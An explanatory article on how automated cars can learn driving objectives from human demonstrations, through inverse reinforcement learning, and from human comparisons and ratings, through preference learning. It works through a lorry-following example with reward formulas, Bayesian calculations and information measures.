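# Learning How a Car Should Drive: Human Demonstrations Compared with Human Ratings of Trajectories

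## Two sources of evidence about how a car should drive

An automated car needs some measure of good driving because it can usually choose among several safe actions. Suppose it comes up behind a slower lorry on a motorway and the next lane is free. It can follow the lorry closely, hang back, or overtake. Human drivers do all three every day, and each is safe if done competently. To learn which the car should do, engineers can study recordings of how people drive, or they can show people several ways of driving and ask which is better, but these two sources may disagree.

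It would be convenient if safety rules settled the matter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out one careful attempt at such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the company Mobileye. For a car behind another vehicle in the same lane, RSS fixes a minimum gap by imagining a bad case. The lorry brakes hard. The car takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, and then it brakes too. The gap d has to be long enough that the two still do not touch:

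d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed and u the lorry's, ρ is the car's response time, a is the most the car might accelerate while responding, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking anyone should expect of the lorry. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last is the distance the lorry covers while stopping, which reduces the gap the car needs. If the sum is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

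Any gap longer than d satisfies the rule, so a car just outside d and a car far behind both comply. So does a car that overtakes without cutting in recklessly. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in the logic of obligation and permission, describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving together with a permission to drive assertively. The permission doesn't specify which of the allowed behaviours is best. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors designed the constraints for extreme cases and would prefer that the car rarely needed them. They leave comfort, desired speed and route to a separate formula that scores driving, which someone still has to write.

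### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory is the path and speed of a car over a stretch of time, usually a few seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it as a function that gives the car's position at each future moment, which also determines its speed. Datasets normally store it as a list of points. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, stores four per second. Following, hanging back and overtaking are three different trajectories from the same starting point.

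Formulas for scoring trajectories mostly use features, which are measured properties of the trajectory. *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) lists speed, acceleration, distance to other vehicles, and jerk as typical features. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it accounts for a fair part of how rough a ride feels. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, also measure time headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed. Headway takes speed into account because a gap that is roomy in slow traffic can be tight on a motorway.

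A reward function turns the features into one number, higher for better driving. The usual form is a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature of the trajectory and each w is the weight the designer, or a learning program, gives it. Behind the lorry, a large weight on the gap makes hanging back the best-scoring trajectory, and a large weight on progress makes overtaking the best. A cautious driver and an impatient one might agree on every f and differ only in the w's. Control engineers often work with a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Some authors give a reward to each moment and add the rewards up along the trajectory; the total then does the same job as R.

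Engineers often set the weights by hand, but this is slow. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), written for the Apollo driving platform, reports that tuning takes substantial human effort and time in simulations and road tests, and gets harder as traffic becomes more complicated. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), discusses deeper problems. The features come in different units, and there is no principled way to convert between a metre of gap, a minute of delay and a passenger's unease, so researchers often find the weights by trial and error. A weighted sum may also be the wrong form, for example if a drive only counts as a success when the car arrives *and* hits nothing. Terms that look sensible can also have unwanted effects. One published reward function penalised changing lanes, which Knox and colleagues point out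 would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They suggest the possibility of expressing every feature in money, but that would probably still require finding out what people are willing to pay, so the trade-offs would still have to come from people.

### Two kinds of evidence, and what engineers do with them

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that a human drove. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two or more trajectories is best. Strictly, a rating is a score that a person gives to one trajectory, for example from 0 to 10, but people also use the word for any human judgement of trajectories, including comparisons.

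Inverse reinforcement learning is one of two quite different ways engineers use demonstrations. It treats the recorded drive as a choice and looks for a reward function that would make that choice sensible. If a driver stayed well back from a lorry although the next lane was free, the method looks for reward weights under which staying back scores well against the alternatives. A planner can use the resulting formula to score new trajectories. Alternatively, as *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* (2023) describes, a program can learn by trial and error to drive in a way that earns a high reward.

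Imitation learning skips the formula. It trains a model to reproduce the recorded trajectories directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training problem as making this average as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

For each of N recorded moments, oᵢ is what the car observed, yᵢ is what the human driver then did, π(oᵢ) is what the model would do, and L measures the difference between yᵢ and π(oᵢ). If most drivers in the recordings hung back behind lorries, the trained model will tend to hang back as well. But an engineer cannot tell from the model how much delay those drivers would have accepted for a given increase in the gap, because the training did not measure that trade-off.

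The term "imitation learning" is not used consistently. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) classify inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning. Many others do the same, reasonably, since both start from demonstrations. The narrower sense, which covers only copying, is useful when the question is whether anyone has inferred an objective. For most large driving models nobody has, at least in the first stage of training. These are "end-to-end" models, single networks that take in camera images and output a trajectory or steering commands. Yang and colleagues find that they largely rely on imitation despite their different designs. *DriveZero* (2026) describes the field the same way but is itself an exception, because its planner learns from a program trained in simulated traffic instead of from human trajectories.

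Engineers can use comparisons and ratings in the same two ways. They can fit a reward function to the data, or they can adjust a driving model directly so that it becomes more likely to produce the trajectories people preferred and less likely to produce the ones they rejected. Both methods are forms of preference learning.

### Testing what a car has learned

Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to check whether a learned reward function is right without already knowing the true one, and nobody knows the true one for driving. So researchers mostly test the driving that the learned function produces, using two families of tests.

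In open-loop testing, the tester shows the model a recording up to some moment, asks for a plan, and compares that plan, which is never carried out, with what the recorded car did next. A common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded trajectories. According to a table in *DriveE2E* (2025), the other road users and the car's own view both come from the log, which makes the test quick and keeps the traffic real. In closed-loop testing, the model controls the car, so each action changes what the model sees next and how the vehicles around it behave, as *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Closed-loop tests nearly always use a simulator, because testing an unproven model on a real road is dangerous.

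In the lorry example, the recorded driver might have stayed behind the lorry. A model that plans a good overtaking manoeuvre would then get a bad open-loop score, because its trajectory is far from the recorded one. A second model that also stays behind but drifts slightly towards the edge of the lane would have a tiny open-loop error. In closed loop, though, each new plan starts from wherever the last error left the car, and Yang and colleagues use this kind of drift to show how a small deviation can build up until the car leaves the drivable area. They add that two trajectories can be equally far from the recorded one even when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) warns that a good open-loop score does not necessarily mean good driving.

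Closed-loop tests also have weaknesses. People often design the scenarios by hand, and simulated road users can behave in ways real ones would not. *DriveE2E* combines a simulated view for the car with replayed trajectories for everyone else, so a lorry in such a test keeps to its recording however sharply the car cuts in front of it. The more relevant weakness here is that a simulator can count collisions and measure progress, but these measurements don't show whether the car should have hung back or overtaken if both would have gone smoothly. To judge that, the tester still needs a reward function or a person.

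### Whose evidence it is

Demonstrations come from drivers, while judgements may come from passengers or from people whose job is to rate trajectories on a screen. Using the term "human preferences" for both makes it easy to overlook this difference.

A passenger doesn't know what the driver is about to do. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driver who has seen a hazard all along but brakes later than the passenger would like. The passenger is briefly afraid because nothing yet shows that the driver has noticed the hazard. The drive was safe and the passenger's experience was bad. Both facts are evidence about good driving, but a recording of the car's movement contains only the first. Much earlier work on driving style assumed that people want a car to drive as they do. Basu and colleagues tested this assumption because being a passenger is a different experience from driving.

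Some researchers ask passengers directly which driving style they prefer. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, repeatedly ask a passenger this question and use the answers to adjust the car's cost function. They also use recorded human driving to build a stand-in decision maker that guides which styles to try, partly so that the passenger experiences fewer unpleasant ones. The same project can therefore use both sources of evidence, with different people providing each.

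A trained rater is neither driving the car nor riding in it. Raters usually work from written criteria, which make their answers more uniform but also mean that a rating reflects the views of whoever wrote the criteria. Nobody asks the other people the car affects, such as lorry drivers, cyclists and residents along the road. Knox and colleagues count all of them as having a stake in how the car drives, and add that the right weighting of their interests may differ between regions with different driving cultures.

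The terms used to describe datasets also need some care. Xu and colleagues drew Waymo's segments from a mixture of manual and automated driving, so a logged trajectory there is not necessarily a human demonstration. Similarly, *DriveCritic* (2025) presents a set of trajectory pairs with human preference annotations, but *DriveJudge* (2026), which uses the validation part of that set, describes the labels as generated by the language model GPT-4 and verified by humans.

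### Cost, content and failure

The main questions in comparing the two sources are how much the data costs, what it captures about how a car should drive, and where it fails.

Demonstrations can be easier to collect than ratings, because anyone who drives a car with the right sensors produces trajectories as a by-product, while ratings require someone to prepare the trajectories and someone to judge each one. But Xu and colleagues, in their survey of training methods, call expert demonstrations costly to collect and often noisy. Dangerous events also remain rare in demonstrations, however many ordinary miles the cars cover. The two sources also differ in how much information each item provides. Basu, in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, a doctoral dissertation built largely on comparisons, concedes that a simple preference is far less informative than demonstration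 data.

A demonstration records what one driver did in particular traffic, with that driver's skill and habits, while a judgement records what someone thinks of driving that somebody else chose to show them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, argue that people find some trajectories hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and also find it hard to give a trajectory a numerical reward. Their method therefore asks people only which of two trajectories is better.

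The two sources therefore fail in different ways. Demonstrations include drivers' mistakes as well as their skill, and they contain few examples of a car recovering from trouble, since competent drivers seldom get into it. Judgements can be uninformative if the trajectories shown are poorly chosen. If a person can choose between two trajectories without giving up any comfort or progress, their answer gives little evidence of how they would trade one against the other.

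Researchers used human demonstrations long before human ratings. ALVINN, an early neural network for steering, was the first to try copying a human driver from camera images, according to *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), and the chip-maker NVIDIA's DAVE-2 later took the same approach. Inverse reinforcement learning developed in parallel. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) traces its use from learning a driving style, through finding a path in a car park, to reproducing individual drivers' styles on motorways. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues used it to replace an expert's hand-tuning of a planner that handles both the choice of manoeuvre and the detailed motion. Researchers turned to comparisons around 2017, when Sadigh and colleagues had a program choose which pairs of simulated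 trajectories to show a person. Public datasets with human judgements appeared in 2025, including DriveCritic's pairs and a Waymo dataset in which trained raters score several possible trajectories for the same rare situation.

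## What observed driving reveals about a driver's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The engineer chooses the features, assumes that the driver tends to choose high-reward trajectories, and searches for the feature weights that make the observed driving probable.

"Tends towards" has to become a formula before anyone can calculate with it. The usual one makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward:

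P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the driver could have chosen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this formula, the best trajectory is the most likely, a slightly worse one is slightly less likely, and a much worse one is unlikely but still possible.

Suppose a driver has decided to stay behind the lorry and can settle at a gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds. A longer gap costs some progress, since other cars keep pulling into it, but it also reduces the unpleasant closeness to the lorry. Now imagine two kinds of driver. The hurried one has the reward 4 × progress − 1 × closeness, and the cautious one has 4 × progress − 4 × closeness. With some invented feature values, the formula gives these probabilities:

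| Gap | Progress | Closeness | Hurried: reward | Hurried: probability | Cautious: reward | Cautious: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.547 | 0.0 | 0.108 |
| 2 s | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.331 | 1.6 | 0.534 |
| 3 s | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.122 | 1.2 | 0.358 |

If an engineer thinks the two kinds of driver are equally common and then sees a 1-second gap, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.547 / (0.547 + 0.108), or about 0.84, that the driver is hurried. A 3-second gap would instead lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.25. A 2-second gap would lower it only to 0.38, because both kinds of driver choose that gap fairly often.

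The calculation depends on the list of alternatives as well as on the weights. The table leaves out overtaking, which belongs on the list only if the next lane was free. In that case, the driver also turned down a trajectory with more progress and less closeness than any of the three in the table, and neither reward function explains that choice very well. If the recording doesn't show the next lane, an analyst can't tell from it whether to include overtaking.

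### Many reward functions fit the same driving

Real engineers have to consider every possible combination of weights, not just two candidate drivers, and many combinations fit the observed driving. In the simplest case, a driver always picks the trajectory with the highest reward and always picks the 1-second gap. In the table, that gap has the highest reward whenever the weight on progress is more than about 2.3 times the penalty on closeness. Weights of 4 and 1 satisfy this, as do 40 and 10, and even 4 and 0, which describe a driver who doesn't mind closeness at all.

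Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given way of behaving optimal. They describe the behaviour as a policy, a rule that fixes what the driver does in each situation. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition. For every situation s and every alternative action a,

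Σ P(s′ | s, a\*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a\* is the action the driver actually takes in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads to the next situation s′. V(s′) is the total reward the driver can expect from s′ onwards if they keep driving in the same way. The condition therefore requires that no other action would lead, on average, to a situation with a higher V. But if the reward is zero everywhere, every V is zero, so both sides are zero and the condition holds for any behaviour.

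Martin lists further cases, also in lecture slides. A constant reward is consistent with any policy. Multiplying a reward function by five doesn't change which behaviour is best, and neither does "shaping", which adds bonuses for reaching certain situations and takes them back when the driver leaves them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because a planner with weights of 40 and 10 picks the same trajectory as one with weights of 4 and 1. But the difference between weights of 4 and 1 and weights of 4 and 0 matters, because the two drivers behave differently when the traffic changes. On a quiet road, dropping back from 1 second to 2 might reduce progress by only 0.05. The driver with weights of 4 and 1 drops back, because doing so loses 0.2 of reward and gains 0.7. The driver with weights of 4 and 0 stays close. Watching the same person on both roads would show which of the two pairs fits.

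Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in one environment does not identify the reward, but they prove that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can. Demonstrations under two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, can also be enough. Their result covers problems with entropy regularization, in which the driver's choices are random in much the way the exponential formula describes. It therefore assumes that the engineer already knows how the driver turns wants into actions.

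### Driving as well as the demonstrator without knowing the reward

Perhaps the engineer doesn't need the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this thought. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected reward of a policy is then w · μ, where w is the list of weights and μ is the list of feature totals the policy produces on average, with later moments counting for less. If the car's totals are close to the driver's, then the car's reward is close to the driver's as well:

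|w · μ(car) − w · μ(driver)| ≤ ‖μ(car) − μ(driver)‖

This holds for any weights of limited size, so it holds for the true weights even if we don't know them. If a car behind the lorry matches a hurried driver's average progress and average closeness, it does as well as that driver under the hurried driver's reward function and under any other weighting of the two features.

Their algorithm builds a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny advantage over every policy on the list. The engineer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them.

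Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations would suffice. With k features, a permitted shortfall ε, a discount factor γ and a permitted failure probability δ, the number is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The number of demonstrations needed grows a little faster than the number of features, and it quadruples when the permitted shortfall is halved. In a test on a large grid, where a simulated expert moved optimally towards hidden rewards, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than programs that copied the expert's moves directly. A copying program has no example to follow in a square the expert never visited, but a learned reward still applies there if the features cover that square.

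The driving experiment used a simulator in which the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second on a three-lane motorway, faster than all the other cars. It can move into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features described the car's position and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. Of the two "right lane" styles, one left the road to avoid cars in that lane and the other came back onto the road to hit them. The last style kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars.

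| Style | Share of drive in collision, demonstrated | Share of drive in collision, learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The demonstrator knew what he was aiming for in each case, which is rare in this field, and the learned weights on collisions agree with his aims. When he ignored other cars, for example, the collision weight was close to zero. But Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory doesn't guarantee that the learned weights match the driver's true ones, and they chose each final policy by looking at it. The nasty style also got positive weights on the middle and right lanes, although the demonstrator was only trying to hit cars. An engineer who didn't know that could easily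 conclude that he preferred those lanes.

In the same simulator, the method learns to hit cars if the demonstrator hits them, since it cannot judge whether a demonstration is good. The guarantee also weakens if the driver cares about something outside the list of features, and the loss can grow with the importance of whatever is missing. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* later applied the approach to a robotic car and inferred the trade-offs in its cost function from a few demonstrated trajectories.

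### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Abbeel and Ng's method also has no principle for choosing among the many mixtures of behaviour that have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed one in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without any basis in the features. When every action has a predictable outcome, the resulting distribution is exactly the exponential formula above.

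Fitting the weights is then fairly simple. The engineer starts with a guess, computes the average features that the guess predicts, and compares them with the average features of the real driving. The difference gives the direction in which to change each weight:

change in weights ∝ observed average features − predicted average features

Suppose an engineer has ten recordings of one driver behind lorries, with one 1-second gap, five 2-second gaps and four 3-second gaps. The average progress is 0.61 and the average closeness is 0.29. With the hurried weights as a starting point, the formula predicts 0.83 and 0.66. The driver made less progress and followed much less closely than predicted, so the engineer lowers the weight on progress a little and raises the penalty on closeness. Repeating this step gives a reward of about 3.2 × progress − 3.7 × closeness, which reproduces the ten recordings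 exactly and is quite near the cautious driver's reward.

Ten recordings are so few that changing one can alter the result substantially. If one of the 3-second gaps had been a 1-second gap, the estimated objective would be 3.6 × progress − 2.9 × closeness, and closeness would matter less than progress instead of more. If the driver had never kept a 1-second gap, the weights would have grown without limit, because only infinite weights give an available choice zero probability. Engineers prevent this by penalising large weights.

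Ziebart and colleagues had much more data. They collected GPS positions from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips on a road map with over 300,000 segments. They described each route with 22 numbers, which gave its miles by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, and its counts of different kinds of turn. They discarded the roughly 30% of trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted one set of weights to a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the other 7,403.

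Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the taxi driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model's prediction matched at least 90% of the real route on 53% of trips, and the fastest route did so on 43%. The model also did better than two earlier kinds of inverse reinforcement learning, by smaller margins. One of these assigns probabilities at each junction instead of to whole routes, so two equally good routes can get different probabilities just because one has a fork in it.

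These results show that the learned weights hold information about how cabbies choose routes. The weights cover only streets and turnings, not how the cabbies drove along them. The test also measured prediction, and weights can predict a driver's habits without describing what the driver would like, let alone the passenger. The researchers assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but a passenger doesn't pay directly for fuel or maintenance. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used the data to predict a driver's next turning and, from part of a route, the destination. Such predictions are useful for warning a driver of a traffic jam ahead, and they work just as well if the driver's habits are bad.

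One set of weights for 25 taxi drivers is an average, and driving styles vary. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, fitted a separate cost function to each person and applied it to the car's motion. They did this because some people like brisk acceleration and others prefer a relaxed ride. Tuning a car's accelerations, following distances and lane changes by hand for each person would be tedious.

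Motion is harder to handle than routes because the possible trajectories form a continuum, so averaging over all of them takes a lot of computation. Kuderer and colleagues replace that average with the features of the single most likely trajectory. This works well if the driver is consistent, but less well if the driver's behaviour varies widely. Using data from real drivers, they learned different cost functions and reproduced different driving styles. Reproducing a person's style ensures comfort only if people want to be driven the way they drive, and Basu found in simulator studies that people wanted a significantly more defensive car.

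### When the driving doesn't show what the driver wants

Everything so far assumes that drivers tend to drive the way they want to, with some random errors. The exponential formula handles some mistakes well. A cautious driver who occasionally misjudges a gap will also keep many sensible ones, and the errors roughly cancel over many recordings.

Habit, however, can mislead the engineer. Suppose a cautious driver learned to drive in dense city traffic and still follows at 1 second out of habit. By the formula, each 1-second gap is about five times as likely from a hurried driver as from a cautious one. After three such gaps the engineer is 99% sure that this driver is hurried, and every further recording increases confidence in the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue more generally that people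 depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated errors of the same kind lead to wrong inferences.

The engineer can allow for a less consistent driver by multiplying all the rewards by a number β below one, which flattens the probabilities. With β at 0.5, one 1-second gap raises the probability of "hurried" to 0.69 instead of 0.84, but three gaps still raise it to 0.92. Flattening slows the inference without changing its direction, because the formula still treats every error as random.

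Limited attention can have the same effect. A driver who glances at the satnav for a few seconds may close up on the lorry without choosing to, and the recording will show the gap but probably not the glance. Limited skill tends to have the opposite effect. Someone who would like to overtake but is nervous about merging will hang back, and the learned weights will then indicate a preference for large gaps. Copying that preference would make little sense, because an automated car might be able to merge perfectly well. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, worried about skill mainly because robot arms are awkward to steer by hand, but they also noted that even a good demonstration may not show how a person wants the robot to behave.

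*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) offers another explanation for the variation in people's driving. It assumes that drivers choose perfectly and that their choices only look random because the observer can't see everything they care about. The driver at 1 second, for example, may have an exit coming up or an impatient van driver behind. The paper proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of its approach, so the same formula can describe either a fallible driver with known features or a perfect driver with hidden ones. The car should do better than the driver did if the driver made an error, but if the engineer is missing a feature, the car should probably defer to the driver until somebody has found it.

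### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of data could settle these questions. They assume the engineer knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner" that represents everything that turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. The engineer sees only the resulting policy π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

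For any reward function at all, such a pair exists. Here are three for the driver at 1 second:

- The driver wants nothing, so R is zero, and the planner produces 1-second gaps whatever the reward is.
- The driver wants to do exactly what the driver does, so R is 1 for each action actually taken and 0 for every other, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The driver wants to avoid doing exactly that, and the planner always picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

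All three predict the driving perfectly, and the last two have opposite reward functions, so a car that optimized the wrong one would do as badly as possible by the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to quantify the risk. If nothing limits the possible planners, then whatever the car does, there is some reward function consistent with the evidence under which it loses at least half the maximum possible.

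Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these implausible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The three pairs can all be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are about as short as any explanation could be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also turns any reasonable pair into its opposite, and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A simplicity rule therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards.

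They also argue that the reasonable explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and in which situations. This is a conjecture, which they support with examples such as people from different cultures explaining the same behaviour differently. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it, and one could invent a language in which the right answer is very short. The argument about the minus sign requires only a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, so it seems more secure.

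Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in this result. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them will be enough to infer goals from behavior. Some are easy to find in driving. For example, the assumption that almost nobody wants to crash is enough to rule out a driver who wants the opposite of everything they appear to want.

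It doesn't rule out the cautious driver with a bad habit, though, who is a much more realistic worry. To allow for such drivers, the engineer has to add them to the list of candidates. Suppose 40% of drivers are hurried, 40% are cautious, and 20% want what cautious drivers want but keep a 1-second gap four times out of five from habit. After one 1-second gap, the probability of "hurried" is 0.52 instead of 0.84. After five in a row it falls to 0.23, because such regularity looks more like habit than hurry. The conclusion reversed because of an assumption about how common and how strong the habit is, and a different guess could easily reverse it again.

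Researchers have tried to learn how people err instead of guessing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the near future. They also mention a program that first assumes errors are random noise, then adapts its model of the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. Each of these methods assumes something about the form the errors take. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hold that no simple model can fully capture how human behaviour relates to human preferences. In practice, the engineer will therefore use a model that is somewhat wrong and has to hope that its errors are small where they matter.

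Another reply is to collect a different kind of evidence. Palan and colleagues first use demonstrations to narrow down the weights, and then ask the person to compare trajectories. In the full version of their method the demonstration is itself one of the options, alongside two new trajectories, and if the person prefers a new one, it takes the demonstration's place in the next question. Before any demonstration they treat all weights up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. Afterwards, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to

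exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under those weights)

where a low β stands for a clumsy demonstrator. The person's answers have a β of their own, so an engineer can trust the answers more than the driving.

This formula leaves out Z, so it never compares the demonstration with its alternatives. In the lorry example, a 3-second gap earns 1.5 under the hurried weights and 1.2 under the cautious ones. The formula therefore makes "hurried" slightly more likely after the driver has hung back, at 0.57, whereas the full calculation gives 0.25. Palan and colleagues intend the result only as a coarse starting point, to be corrected using the answers.

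Choosing between trajectories is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here too, and the engineer still needs a model of how a person's choices relate to what the person wants. But the cautious driver with the city habit isn't driving when comparing two trajectories, so the habit has less chance to interfere. If the driver's answers and driving imply different weights, the engineer at least knows there is a discrepancy to explain.

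## What comparisons and ratings reveal about an objective

To learn from a comparison, an engineer needs a formula for how people's answers depend on their reward functions. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

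P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ is logistic. If the two rewards are equal, the person picks A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Under this model, people sometimes make mistakes, most often when the two trajectories are about equally good.

Suppose a passenger watches two clips of a car following the lorry, one with a 2-second gap and one with a 1-second gap, and prefers the 2-second gap. A hurried passenger values the gaps at 2.5 and 3.0 respectively, and would give this answer with probability σ(2.5 − 3.0), or 0.38. A cautious passenger values them at 1.6 and 0, and would give it with probability σ(1.6), or 0.83. If the two kinds of passenger are equally common, by Bayes' rule the probability that this passenger is cautious is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.38), or about 0.69. If the passenger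 had preferred the 1-second gap, the probability of a hurried passenger would have been 0.79.

This is the exponential formula of maximum-entropy inference applied to only two trajectories. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the similarity to describe many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options. It applies the exponential formula to each set, with β measuring how reliably the person picks the better option. In a comparison, the set contains two trajectories and the engineer knows both. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the driver could have driven, and the engineer has to guess what those were, including whether the next lane was free. Jeon and colleagues see a trade-off, because a driver chooses from far more options than anyone could show on a screen, but an engineer who gets the set wrong may infer the wrong reward.

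### How much one answer can tell

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, point out. It usually carries much less. They calculate what a question can be expected to reveal as a difference between two uncertainties:

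expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

H is the entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the engineer's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the engineer knew the person's reward function, because people answer somewhat randomly. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the engineer can't predict.

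For the lorry, with hurried and cautious people equally common, the formula gives:

| What the engineer observes | Expected information |
|---|---|
| A comparison of the 2-second and 3-second gaps | 0.01 bits |
| A comparison of the 1-second and 2-second gaps | 0.16 bits |
| A drive, with all three gaps available | 0.18 bits |
| A comparison of the 1-second and 3-second gaps | 0.27 bits |
| A ranking of all three gaps | 0.32 bits |

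The best comparison is about 19 times as informative as the worst, which is why researchers put effort into choosing questions. It's also more informative than the drive, because both kinds of driver often keep a 2-second gap, which the comparison leaves out. It has this advantage because there are only three gaps and two kinds of driver. A real drive is a choice among countless trajectories and can provide information about many features at once.

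Each answer also tends to provide less information as learning goes on, because the engineer can predict more of the answers. If the reward function is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, the total number of answers needed can become very large. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of comparisons.

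Rankings and scores both draw more information from each person. Three trajectories have six possible orders, so a ranking can provide up to 2.6 bits. An engineer can treat it as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. If the passenger puts the 2-second gap first, the 3-second gap next and the 1-second gap last, the probability of "cautious" rises to 0.87. But the three pairs within a ranking aren't independent, and an engineer who counted them as three separate answers would be overconfident.

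A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to about 3.5 bits. It can also show how much better one trajectory is than another. A passenger who rates the three gaps 2, 8 and 7 shows the engineer that the 1-second gap is far worse than the others, which a single comparison could not show.

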